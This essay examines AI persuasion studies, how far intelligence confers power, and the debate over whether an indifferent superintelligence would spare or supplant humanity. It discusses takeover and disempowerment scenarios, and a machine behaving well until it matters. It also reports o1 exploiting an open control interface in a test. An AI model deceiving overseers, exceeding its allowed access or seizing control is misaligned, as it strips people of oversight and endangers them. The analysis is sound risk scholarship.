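Persuasion matters because a machine that could change people's minds would need no laboratory or robots of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

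The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
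| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They went on to write longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

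The coached debaters had written about 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved.

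This is good evidence that the AI's advantage in these conversations came mostly from how much it wrote. At human speed, it reasoned and argued only about as well as some of the best debaters in the world. However, the AI was just instructed to write short messages, and a model trained specifically to do so might do better.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against one's interests. They had already made this point about an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus.

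Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation with an AI would therefore have little effect by the following year. Daily conversations might have more, but the experiments did not test that.

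### Judging a plan that nobody can follow

In these experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as true ones were. A person who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may therefore learn very little from how convincing the machine sounds.

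Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person looking for the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 might have to try dividing it by 23 different primes. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. No known method could find the factors of a 600-digit number on today's computers, but a laptop could check them in an instant. A computer can also check a formal proof, as with the solutions to Erdős's conjectures, even if no person has understood it.

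People can often check inventions in a similar way, by trying them out. A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, although it will miss side effects that take longer to appear. Plans for a war, a merger or a new economic policy are much harder to check, because they may take years to play out, other things change in the meantime, and nobody can run them twice. People would therefore probably recognise a better reasoner's lead sooner in mathematics and engineering than in strategy.

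People who cannot judge a plan could still judge the planner by its record. But a planner whose plans fail one time in ten still has about a 12 per cent chance of getting twenty right in a row, and a planner that wanted to mislead people could behave well until it mattered. Requiring plans that people can understand avoids this problem but means rejecting some plans that might be better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect this to be true of few other fields.

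### When ideas get harder to find

Even a much better reasoner might soon find that the easy discoveries had run out. The philosopher Thorstad raises this objection to the singularity hypothesis, a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument gives the example of computer chips. For decades their capacity doubled about every two years, but by one leading estimate, the productivity of the research behind this growth fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by half roughly every ten years. Research effort therefore had to grow by about 7 per cent a year to maintain that pace. A machine that doubled every researcher's productivity once would offset about ten years of this decline.

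This is decent evidence about research by human minds, whose basic abilities have hardly changed since 1971, but weaker evidence about better minds, which might easily solve problems that people find hard. Thorstad expects machines to meet diminishing returns too, because the simplest discoveries will already have been made. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he adds that even a small decline in returns becomes substantial over many cycles of self-improvement.

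Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of the objection, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". In many problems, each equal step of progress takes several times as much computing as the last. If a million copies of von Neumann accomplished only slightly more than one copy, nobody would think them worth building. His main reply is the evidence from human evolution, which is about how intelligence reached the human level, not how it would progress beyond that.

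*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out how economists model the contest between better researchers and harder problems. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing, and let L be the total research labour. The rate at which A improves is

δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of a researcher. The number λ is at most 1, and is lower the more that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The number β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research, L is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A. Substituting this gives

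δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency more than doubles the rate of progress, and growth accelerates. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling efficiency makes progress 2.3 times as fast. If β is 0.8 instead, progress becomes only 1.7 times as fast, so growth slows in percentage terms. Whether growth accelerates depends on the values of λ and β for AI research, which nobody knows.

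Mathematically, accelerating growth in this model reaches infinity on a particular date. The paper shows that this cannot happen unless the time needed to build each new generation shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes six months to design, train and test, there are two generations a year, however much each one improves. Progress could still be extremely fast, but its speed would depend on how much better each generation was than the last, much as the search for a disease's cause depends on how much each weekly experiment rules out.

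The same paper points out that models of this kind describe an efficiency or labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. They count how much ordinary research AI systems can do. Economists have avoided modelling better thinking because it is hard to measure. The paper treats the models as something of a lower bound, because machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

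AI companies already use their systems to help build new ones. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), a trade report, puts the code shipped per Anthropic engineer per quarter at eight times its 2021–2025 level. This increase in output shows that AI has changed how programmers work, but it does not mean that Anthropic's research moves eight times as fast.

Writing code is only part of research. If it took 40 per cent of a team's time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would speed up by a factor of less than 1.7, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold gain in coding would double the pace of research only if coding had taken at least 57 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code. More code per engineer can mean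 more finished work, but it can also mean longer programs or projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

*Beyond Superintelligence* also mentions an AI agent that modified itself and raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, from 20 to 50 per cent. This is closer to an improvement in quality, since the score is the share of problems the agent solved. But a program can raise its score by using its existing abilities better, and these gains may run out quickly.

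### Reasoning and power

A mind could reason far better than any person and still have little influence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people get theirs from knowledge and technology, much as Henrich argued about culture. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* adds that board games give people the wrong intuitions because the games are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Political leaders are powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept their authority, and greater intelligence alone would not give anyone else that authority.

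This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever machine would outwit everybody, but it is weaker where a contest does depend on reasoning, even if one side has far more people. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, who chose each move by majority vote with help from several strong young players. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its best individual members could have. Kasparov still won after 62 moves and four months, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

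Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that people will have AI too, and they see no useful sense in which a machine would be more intelligent than people working with its help. This holds if people can make good use of advice that is better than their own thinking, but the persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that they can. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, accepts that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact. Slow adoption would delay a machine's influence but not prevent it.

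Organisations might also hand over power because it is profitable. A company whose machine makes better investments than its managers has a reason to let the machine decide, and its competitors then have a reason to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage this, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. That argument weakens as mistakes become rarer. They also admit that when a person has to approve every decision, the person tends to approve without checking or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and strict limits on which systems and data a machine can reach. Limits on access work even if nobody understands the machine's reasoning, but an auditor still has to recognise bad decisions, some of which look good for years.

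## Being ignored and being supplanted

A mind that reasons far better than people could leave their lives much as they are, or it could take over what they depend on. The difference shows in who controls the resources people need (land, food, energy and money), who does the work people rely on to supply themselves and earn an income, and who makes the decisions that determine what happens to them, from the route of a road to whether their country goes to war.

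A more capable mind ignores people if it takes no interest in them and they keep the resources and decisions they depend on. It supplants them if it takes over the resources, work or decisions they depend on. Several writers have made a similar distinction, but "ignored" and "supplanted" are convenient labels rather than established terms for it.

Taking something over is different from doing it on someone's behalf. Hospital managers who let a program draw up the staff rota have delegated the job, and they can go back to writing rotas by hand if the program's are bad. If nobody remembers how to do that, or the managers can no longer switch the program off, the program has taken over the job, even if the managers still sign the rota every week.

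People can also lose one of the three things without the others. Hutter expected governments to stop paying his salary when they could get the same research from a digital version of him, "essentially for free". He would lose his work, but he could still vote and spend his savings. Those savings might run out, though, and people who think that lost wages lead to worse losses often point to what happened to horses after engines arrived.

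### Inward and outward explosions

The closest precedent for the distinction is Hutter's account of how rapid machine progress would look to people who took no part in it. He imagined a society of intelligent programs that design better and better computers to run on, and better robots to build those computers. People are too slow and too limited to contribute much, and soon they can only watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". What happens to people next depends on whether the machines grow inwards or outwards.

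In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into more and more efficient computers until it reaches the limits of physics. The programs' affairs soon move too fast for people to follow. For a while people can record them and watch the recordings in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. If the programs live a thousand times faster than people, one day's recording takes nearly three years to watch at a human pace, and in that time the programs live through another 2,700 years. Eventually the recording equipment cannot keep up either. Hutter compared this to watching a black hole from a safe distance, since people might still measure crude properties such as heat, but he doubted that they would connect the measurements with intelligence.

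He supported this with an argument about compression. A well-compressed file contains no obvious patterns, because the compression method would have used any pattern to make the file shorter. If a society compressed everything it stored and sent, its data would therefore look like random noise to anyone who didn't know the method. This is a good reason to expect people not to understand the machines, but no reason to think people would be safe from them, since an encrypted order to attack also looks like noise to the country it targets.

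In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers, whose efficiency stays the same. People soon have to compete with the machines for resources. Hutter thought that people, as the weaker side, would "probably only have the option to flee", and that this would work only for a while. If some people left Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and the machines began to spread at half the speed of light a hundred years later, the machines would catch up with them 25 years after that. Hutter wrote that this would end the people's existence or convert it, presumably into a form that could live among the machines. He called the outward explosion a threat, though he found the inward one interesting.

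Technology was growing in both directions when he wrote, since people were building faster computers and more of them. He did not predict which direction would dominate. He noted that people had recently turned from exploring new places to exploring virtual worlds, partly because the remaining places, the deep sea and space, are expensive to reach. An inward explosion has to stop when computers reach their physical limit, and an outward one when the accessible matter runs out.

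Hutter's two cases do not quite match being ignored and being supplanted, because they concern only matter. Programs confined to a single building could still run every bank and draft every law, leaving people with their land but without control over those decisions. An inward explosion could also use more and more energy. A computer that performs ten times as many operations, each with a fifth of the energy, uses twice as much electricity. Outward growth might do people little harm at first if it began with asteroids that nobody was using, but an outward explosion that started on Earth would be much harder for people to live with.

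### Machines that lose interest

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem tells a story about machines that ignore people. The United States spends $276 billion on a series of computers, each meant to be a better military strategist than the last. One of them, Golem XII, refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and the government has it dismantled. Its replacement, Golem XIV, tells a meeting of military experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world. Threats to dismantle it have no effect. The most powerful machine, Honest Annie, stops answering questions after nine months of training.

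These machines turn down the power that people offer them, so the generals keep their jobs. But the army and navy in the story have already spent $46 billion preparing to reorganise their high command around the new strategist. If they had finished and dismissed the officers who knew how to plan a defence, Annie's silence would have been a disaster. A machine could therefore supplant people first and ignore them afterwards, which might be worse than ignoring them from the start.

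Golem XIV keeps talking to people for some years and gives them lectures. It is hard to know what to make of this. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, a page on the author's official website, includes the story's instructions for first-time visitors, who should remember that Golem may behave as if it had a personality, but that this results from intentions largely unknown to them.

Honest Annie has no interest in people. Terrorists' attempts to destroy both machines keep failing, and the narrator of the afterword believes, though he cannot prove it, that Annie is responsible. He compares Annie's attitude to his own when flies disturb his work. He chases them away, and if they keep coming back he swats them, without wondering why they crawl over his papers. Annie stays out of human affairs until people disturb it, and then increases its countermeasures step by step. The terrorists also considered forcing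 the government to dismantle the machines, and the narrator thinks the result might have been catastrophic if they had succeeded.

Annie's attitude to people would have been the same before and after such a catastrophe. The only difference would have been that people had become an obstacle.

In the end both machines leave. According to the narrator, physics allowed them no further development on Earth. This was Lem's choice, and it matters because machines that could still use the Earth's matter and energy would have had less reason to leave. The story illustrates indifference clearly, but it is not evidence that real machines would behave the same way.

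### Ants, gorillas and pets

People who write about superintelligence often compare how it might treat humans with how humans treat animals. These comparisons help test the definitions because the facts about animals are not in dispute.

*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) uses the example of an ant colony under a planned housing estate to explain how a machine could destroy people without hating them. The ants want underground colonies and the people want houses. The people have bulldozers, so they build the houses and the ants die, though nobody has any feelings about ants. Torres added that a machine could cause harm without having feelings, as a bulldozer does if somebody wedges its throttle open.

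The example assumes the builders already have bulldozers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about intelligence and power applies here too, but it doesn't affect what the example shows about motives. The builders are equally indifferent to the ants in the field and the ants under the houses, and they ignore one colony and supplant the other only because of where the architect drew the foundations. Since indifference is an attitude and being supplanted is a change in one's position, knowing that a machine would be indifferent to people is not enough to predict what would happen to them.

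Gorillas are a harder case. They find their own food and run their own groups, but their survival depends on whether people clear the forest, hunt in it, or guard it. If a government has decided where the forest ends and how many tourists may visit, people have taken over decisions on which the gorillas depend, and have supplanted them in that respect. If nobody has any plans for the forest, it seems more accurate to say that people ignore the gorillas.

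It makes sense to distinguish being ignored from being supplanted, and to accept that being ignored is insecure. People could clear any forest where gorillas live, but if that were enough to supplant all gorillas, the ants in the field would count as supplanted too, because the builders could extend the estate there next year. No creature could then be ignored by a much stronger one. People whom a superintelligence ignored would still own their land and elect their governments, but only until it had a use for something they had.

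Pets are in the opposite situation from the ants. An owner decides what a dog eats, where it lives, whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies, so the owner has supplanted it almost completely. Many owners love their dogs and look after them well. A stronger mind could likewise supplant people without making them miserable, but they would have no way to insist on good treatment.

In the best future Vinge could imagine, people would become their own successors, and those who chose to stay as they were would receive "benign treatment", perhaps even with the appearance of being the masters of godlike slaves. But if the slaves could overrule their masters whenever it mattered, people would no longer make the decisions.

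Vinge wrote that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility" and asked readers to think of the different ways that people relate to animals. He described minds of roughly human ability that work as parts of much greater ones. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so dedicated to one task that they would have been put in a mental hospital in his day. He did not expect any of them to be flesh-and-blood humans, but he thought they might be the nearest thing to humans in the new world.

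Cattle are a real example of the same point. Farmers take a strong interest in cattle, and cattle far outnumber gorillas as a result, but few people would want to be cattle. A machine that took an interest in people could be worse for them than an indifferent one. The table shows how attitude and position combine.

| Attitude of the stronger side | The weaker side keeps its resources, work and decisions | The stronger side takes over some or all of them |
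|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Ants in the field beside the houses; people while Honest Annie leaves them alone | Ants under the houses; people in Hutter's outward explosion |
| Kind | Wild birds that people enjoy watching | Pets; gorillas in a guarded park |
| Wants to use the weaker side | Wild whales that tour boats visit | Cattle |

Only the top left cell counts as being ignored, and the right-hand column counts as being supplanted. Even in the right-hand column, the stronger side's attitude affects how it uses its position. Its attitude also affects how easily a creature moves from the left column to the right. People who enjoy watching birds might pay to move a building away from nests, while an indifferent builder would do so only if it cost almost nothing. Arguments about indifferent machines therefore depend heavily on how much the machines would have to give up to spare the Earth.

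In practice, the two outcomes could occur together. Humans have differing attitudes to gorillas, and if there were several superintelligences, their attitudes to people might differ too. A single machine might also supplant people in some countries and ignore them in others.

### What people could still follow

Whether people could do anything about their position depends partly on whether they could understand what the machine was doing. A machine that was only faster could slow down. Hutter suggested that the programs might talk to people in slow motion, at the rate a human brain could absorb information. For a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person, waiting one minute for an answer would feel like waiting a week. A machine with no interest in people would hardly bother, but one with even a slight interest could leave the conversation to a slow copy of itself. People could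 also study recordings without the machine's help. In principle, then, people could still understand a machine that was only faster, although the help would get less useful as the machines sped up.

Slowing down a machine's reasoning does not help people follow it if they lack the ideas it uses. Chess players can watch a grandmaster's game as slowly as they like and still not see the reason for a move. Hutter doubted that slow-motion recordings of superintelligent machines would be enough, because he thought people were probably far below the upper limit of intelligence. If they are not far below it, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people "but not incomprehensibly so".

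He also did not think that connecting brains to computers would solve the problem for long. The brain's capacity would stay fixed while the artificial part grew, so the brain would eventually become superfluous and the person would in effect have joined the machines.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores the gap between the ideas humans and ants can grasp by imagining people devoted to serving ants. Because of this devotion, indifference and hostility play no part. In some versions of the story, the people may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so a fungus wipes out many colonies. In another version, the people may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its nest, but they can't use an antifungal.

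Giving the people more freedom creates different problems. In one version, people feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that is attacking a colony, so they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the nests to kill them. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before they are killed. If the ants understood this, they would rather have no people at all, but they have no concept of a farm and could not follow an explanation. In a kinder version, a council of people tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand, but its members disagree.

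These stories suggest that it may be hard to benefit fully from a much better mind and still make the decisions. If the ants allow only what they can understand, they will miss the antifungal, but if they allow everything, they give people control of their future, even if those people mean well. A machine that cared about people could therefore supplant them because it had no other way to give them the help they needed.

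Ants are probably too pessimistic a comparison for people, though. A child can learn in an afternoon what a germ is, which no ant could, and people built microscopes to see things their ancestors had no concept of. Conitzer accepts that the comparison fails in several ways. He also suggests that researchers who expect to give a superintelligence useful instructions may have a much smaller gap in mind than the one between people and ants. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned some of them, which suggests that the gap between people and the first machines to surpass them might be this smaller kind, but it is little evidence about machines far more capable than those.

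If the gap in reasoning were large, people might be unable to tell from a machine's reasons whether it was going to ignore them or supplant them, just as an ant cannot tell a surveyor from someone out for a walk. They could still measure how much land, electricity and money the machine controlled, and check whether they were able to switch it off, without understanding its plans. Control over decisions would be the hardest to monitor. If a machine got its way by persuading people, they would go on voting and signing contracts as before, and the land registry and company accounts would show nothing unusual.

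## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone

If people could not infer a machine's intentions from its reasoning, they could still ask what it would gain by disturbing them. Some writers think a superintelligence with no interest in people would gain so little that it would leave them alone. Others think it would destroy them without meaning to, as builders destroy the ants under a new house.

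### Reasons to go elsewhere

Earth holds about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass and intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that wanted matter and energy would find nearly all of both elsewhere. A solar panel in space near Earth's orbit can receive about 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, while the average square metre of ground receives less than 200 because of night, cloud and the low angle of the Sun. Leaving Earth need not take much energy. Lifting a kilogram clear of its gravity takes at least 63 million joules, a little more than two days' electricity for a British household, though real rockets use many times that.

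Machines may also work better in conditions that would kill a person. Air and water corrode metal, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of data is proportional to the computer's temperature. That minimum is about a hundred times lower in deep space, at three degrees above absolute zero, than in a warm room. Present-day chips use thousands of times more than the minimum, so the difference would matter only to far more efficient machines. In a vacuum, however, a machine can lose heat only by radiation. A surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than two square kilometres of radiating surface. Seawater would carry the heat away much faster.

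Taking the Earth from eight billion people, some of them with nuclear weapons, could also be more trouble than it was worth. People could probably wipe out jellyfish if they made it a priority, but a swimmer who sees one can go to another beach. Species of very unequal power often avoid, cooperate with or neglect one another. If bees could have foreseen modern humans, they might have feared for their lives, but farmers now protect them because crops need pollinating. Greater capability makes extermination easier, but also avoidance and cooperation, so on this view it is not enough reason to expect the worst.

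People tend to leave other creatures alone only until they have a use for the places where those creatures live, so the record is less reassuring than it looks. New abilities also create new uses. Stone Age fishermen had no use for the metals on the deep seabed, but mining companies do. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them around. He thinks people still keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful.

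### Why indifference might not protect people

Soares was writing about a machine that did not care about people at all. He and Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online companion to their book. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whatever a machine is trying to do, more energy and matter will usually let it do more, or do it sooner.
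2. Earth is the nearest supply, because the machine starts there.
3. Taking what is on Earth does not stop the machine from taking everything else as well.
4. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first.

If all four are true, an indifferent machine has several reasons to use up what people live on and no reason to spare it.

The claim that more resources are nearly always useful has exceptions. A machine that only wanted to prove one theorem might stop when it had a proof, and Lem's fictional computer Honest Annie lost interest in people without taking anything from them. A machine might also grow only by making its existing computers more efficient, as in Hutter's inward explosion. Yudkowsky answers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the argument needs only one machine that keeps seeking resources.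 If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he wrote, the company would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing machine might even build a more ambitious one to do its work.

He illustrated this with a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to steal secret text by breaking into a program on another computer, but a fault in the test had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an added instruction to print the text. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine would want more energy once it had finished its task.

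Several machines might also restrain each other. If most of them were content with a few gigawatts, they could try to stop one that kept expanding, but they would need to be strong enough and have some reason to care.

It is hard to dispute that a machine could take Earth's resources and everyone else's too, though some of these resources are very small. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. This seems about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in a day and a half, and a machine that could capture all of the Sun's output would get it in about a twenty-thousandth of a second. Such a machine would burn the forests only if it were in a great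 hurry or did not care at all about what it destroyed.

### The price of a little sunlight

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that superintelligence is safe because the solar system is so large. In reply, Yudkowsky worked out what it would cost a machine to leave Earth its sunlight. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres, 150 million kilometres away. The share of sunlight that it intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

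πr² / 4πd² = 6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

A machine could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap for Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The same share of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, is about $77. Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

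Commenters replied that Arnault does give money away, and one put his total at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in question. Another argued that Arnault turns down strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, whereas only one Earth needs sunlight. Someone else answered that Earth would have competitors, because if a superintelligence helped the species that built it, every earlier generation of AI might ask for help too, each claiming to have made it possible.

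Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. His claim was only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small share of its wealth for something it does not want, which is compatible with Arnault doing some good. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make about two billion, and there are far more than two billion things to buy.

The comparison therefore refutes the argument that a large solar system is enough to keep people safe, but it is little evidence of how likely a machine is to care about them. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that if a machine did care, people would not need the solar system to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take much more, because plants store only a small part of the light that falls on them,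 but it would still take only a small share of Earth's sunlight.

### Slight kindness

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment beneath Soares's essay that a machine might spare people even if it hardly cared about them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. People already spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and Christiano thought they would spend more than a trillionth even on respecting gods they do not believe in.

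Soares replied that he had been discussing only a completely indifferent machine, and that most people who ask why an AI would kill them do not yet accept that even such a machine would. He and Christiano mainly disagreed about whether complete indifference is likely. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in general. Christiano thinks that preferences form in messy ways, so it is hard to be confident that a machine trained among people would have no concern for them at all. He could see an argument for putting the chance of slight concern as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

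Humans give some weight to weaker creatures, which is some evidence for Christiano's view. But they are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, and they have often set kindness aside when it was inconvenient. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI reminding people that their national parks are mostly land nobody had a better use for.

A machine could also care about people in a way that did them no good. Soares suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals. A machine with a slight fondness for something like humans might similarly replace them with a version it preferred. This is a problem if the machine cares about having humans in the world, but less of one if it cares about what the existing humans want, since they would object to being replaced.

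A machine might also spare people because somebody else made it worthwhile. It might expect to meet aliens, for instance, and want to show them that it did not betray those who had helped it. Christiano and others take such possibilities seriously. Soares agreed that a machine might store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he would still call the people dead. Whether people could secure their own survival through trade depends on comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

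### Weighing people against the cost

Both sides can state their case with the same inequality. People survive if

w > c

where w is the largest share of its eventual resources that the machine would give up to keep them alive, and c is the share that keeping them alive would cost. If a machine is completely indifferent, w is zero, so any positive cost is enough to doom people. Anyone who thinks that an indifferent machine would still leave people alone has to argue that c is zero or negative, either because the machine does not want more resources or because killing people would cost more than it gained. Christiano instead accepts that c is positive and argues that w is probably larger.

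The cost varies enormously with the machine's circumstances, as some rough calculations show.

| What the machine gives up | Share of its resources |
|---|---|
| 800 gigawatts, if it controls only the Sun | 2 × 10^-15 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth, if it controls only the Sun | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| One month's delay in spreading to other galaxies | 1.5 × 10^-11 |
| One month's delay, if it values the future 2 per cent less each year | about 1 in 600 |
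| Four weeks' delay in a race against machines that double in size every week | about 94 per cent |

The universe is expanding, so the longer a superintelligence waits to send out spacecraft, the more galaxies move permanently out of its reach. A spacecraft that left now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach anything within about 16.5 billion light-years, measured at today's distances. That radius shrinks by one light-year every year, so the volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion each year. For a machine that planned to use the whole region, this loss would matter far more than Earth's sunlight, since the Sun is one of an enormous number of stars.

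A small share of such a large region is still a lot. If the region contains about 20 billion galaxies, a year's delay loses three or four of them. Whether a slight concern for people could outweigh that depends on the kind of concern. Someone who gives a thousandth of their income to a bird charity gives more as they get richer, but someone who merely prefers a garden with birds to an otherwise identical one without them might give up nothing for the birds, however rich they became. Christiano's argument works only if the machine's concern for people is like the first person's concern for birds, because a machine with the second kind would choose the galaxies.

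The length of the delay would depend mainly on waste heat. All energy machines use on Earth eventually becomes heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and people use about 20 trillion watts of energy. If machines raised energy use to 600 times today's level, the heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by six or seven degrees, before counting effects such as melting ice. Energy use that doubled every month would reach that level in a little over nine months. Christiano therefore thought the side effects of rapid industry were a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

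A machine could move its industry into space before Earth became too hot. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay the machine's growth by closer to a month than a year. He found the faster timetable he associated with Soares and Yudkowsky's institute implausible, but said the delay under it would be only hours or days.

Waste heat would still be a problem once the machine had built its collectors around the Sun. The If Anyone Builds It companion site explains that collectors nearer the Sun than Earth would orbit faster, so a gap that let sunlight through would not stay in line with the planet by itself. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation. If they radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from sunlight. With a gap for sunlight as well, it would receive twice as much as today, which would raise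 its average temperature by around 50 degrees. Without the gap, Earth would be dark but not necessarily frozen, though Soares had expected it to freeze. Plants would die either way. The machine would have to aim its waste heat away from Earth, which is probably possible but takes some effort.

A superintelligence that left people alive might also have to use resources to guard them, because they might build another superintelligence. Soares argued that killing them would be much easier than monitoring everyone closely enough to prevent this, especially if they were trying to avoid detection. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that the machine could run several superintelligent police officers for every person, since they would use little more energy than the people themselves. At a kilowatt per person, the guards would need about 8 trillion watts. That is around two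 parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output, but more than twice the electricity that the whole world generates now. The motive to eliminate possible rivals is therefore strongest when the machine has only just taken control, because it might not yet have enough power to guard everyone. A few years later, it might be able to do so easily.

The machine could also prevent a rival by controlling the factories that make advanced computer chips, without killing or watching everyone. People would survive, but they could no longer decide what to build. The rival-machine argument may not show that people would die, but it is a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence would ignore them.

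Competition between machines could make delay far more damaging, because a delay that barely affects machines as a group can ruin one of them. If every machine doubled in size each week, one that paused for four weeks would end up with a sixteenth of what it would otherwise have had. If all the machines paused together, the loss would again be tiny, so much depends on whether they could make agreements and keep them. Machines that reason very well might be good at this, but they would also be good at finding ways to cheat.

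Impatience has a similar effect. Human investors commonly value money next year a few per cent less than money now. A machine that discounted the future by 2 per cent a year would consider a month's delay about a hundred million times worse than a perfectly patient machine would. It would probably also be easier to bargain with, because it would rather have something now than wait for everything.

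The inequality assumes that the machine compares the two sides and acts on the result. People often never get round to giving a few pence to a cause they would gladly support, and organisations are poor at pursuing very small aims unrelated to their main work. A machine with a slight wish to save people might likewise fail to act on it, although one managing the industry of a whole solar system might find it easier to attend to small things.

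### Estimates of how many would die

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50 per cent. He thought three causes were more likely than complete indifference. AI systems at war with each other might take resources that people need if doing so helped them win. A weaker system might kill people, or threaten to, because it could not take control otherwise. Or a system might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

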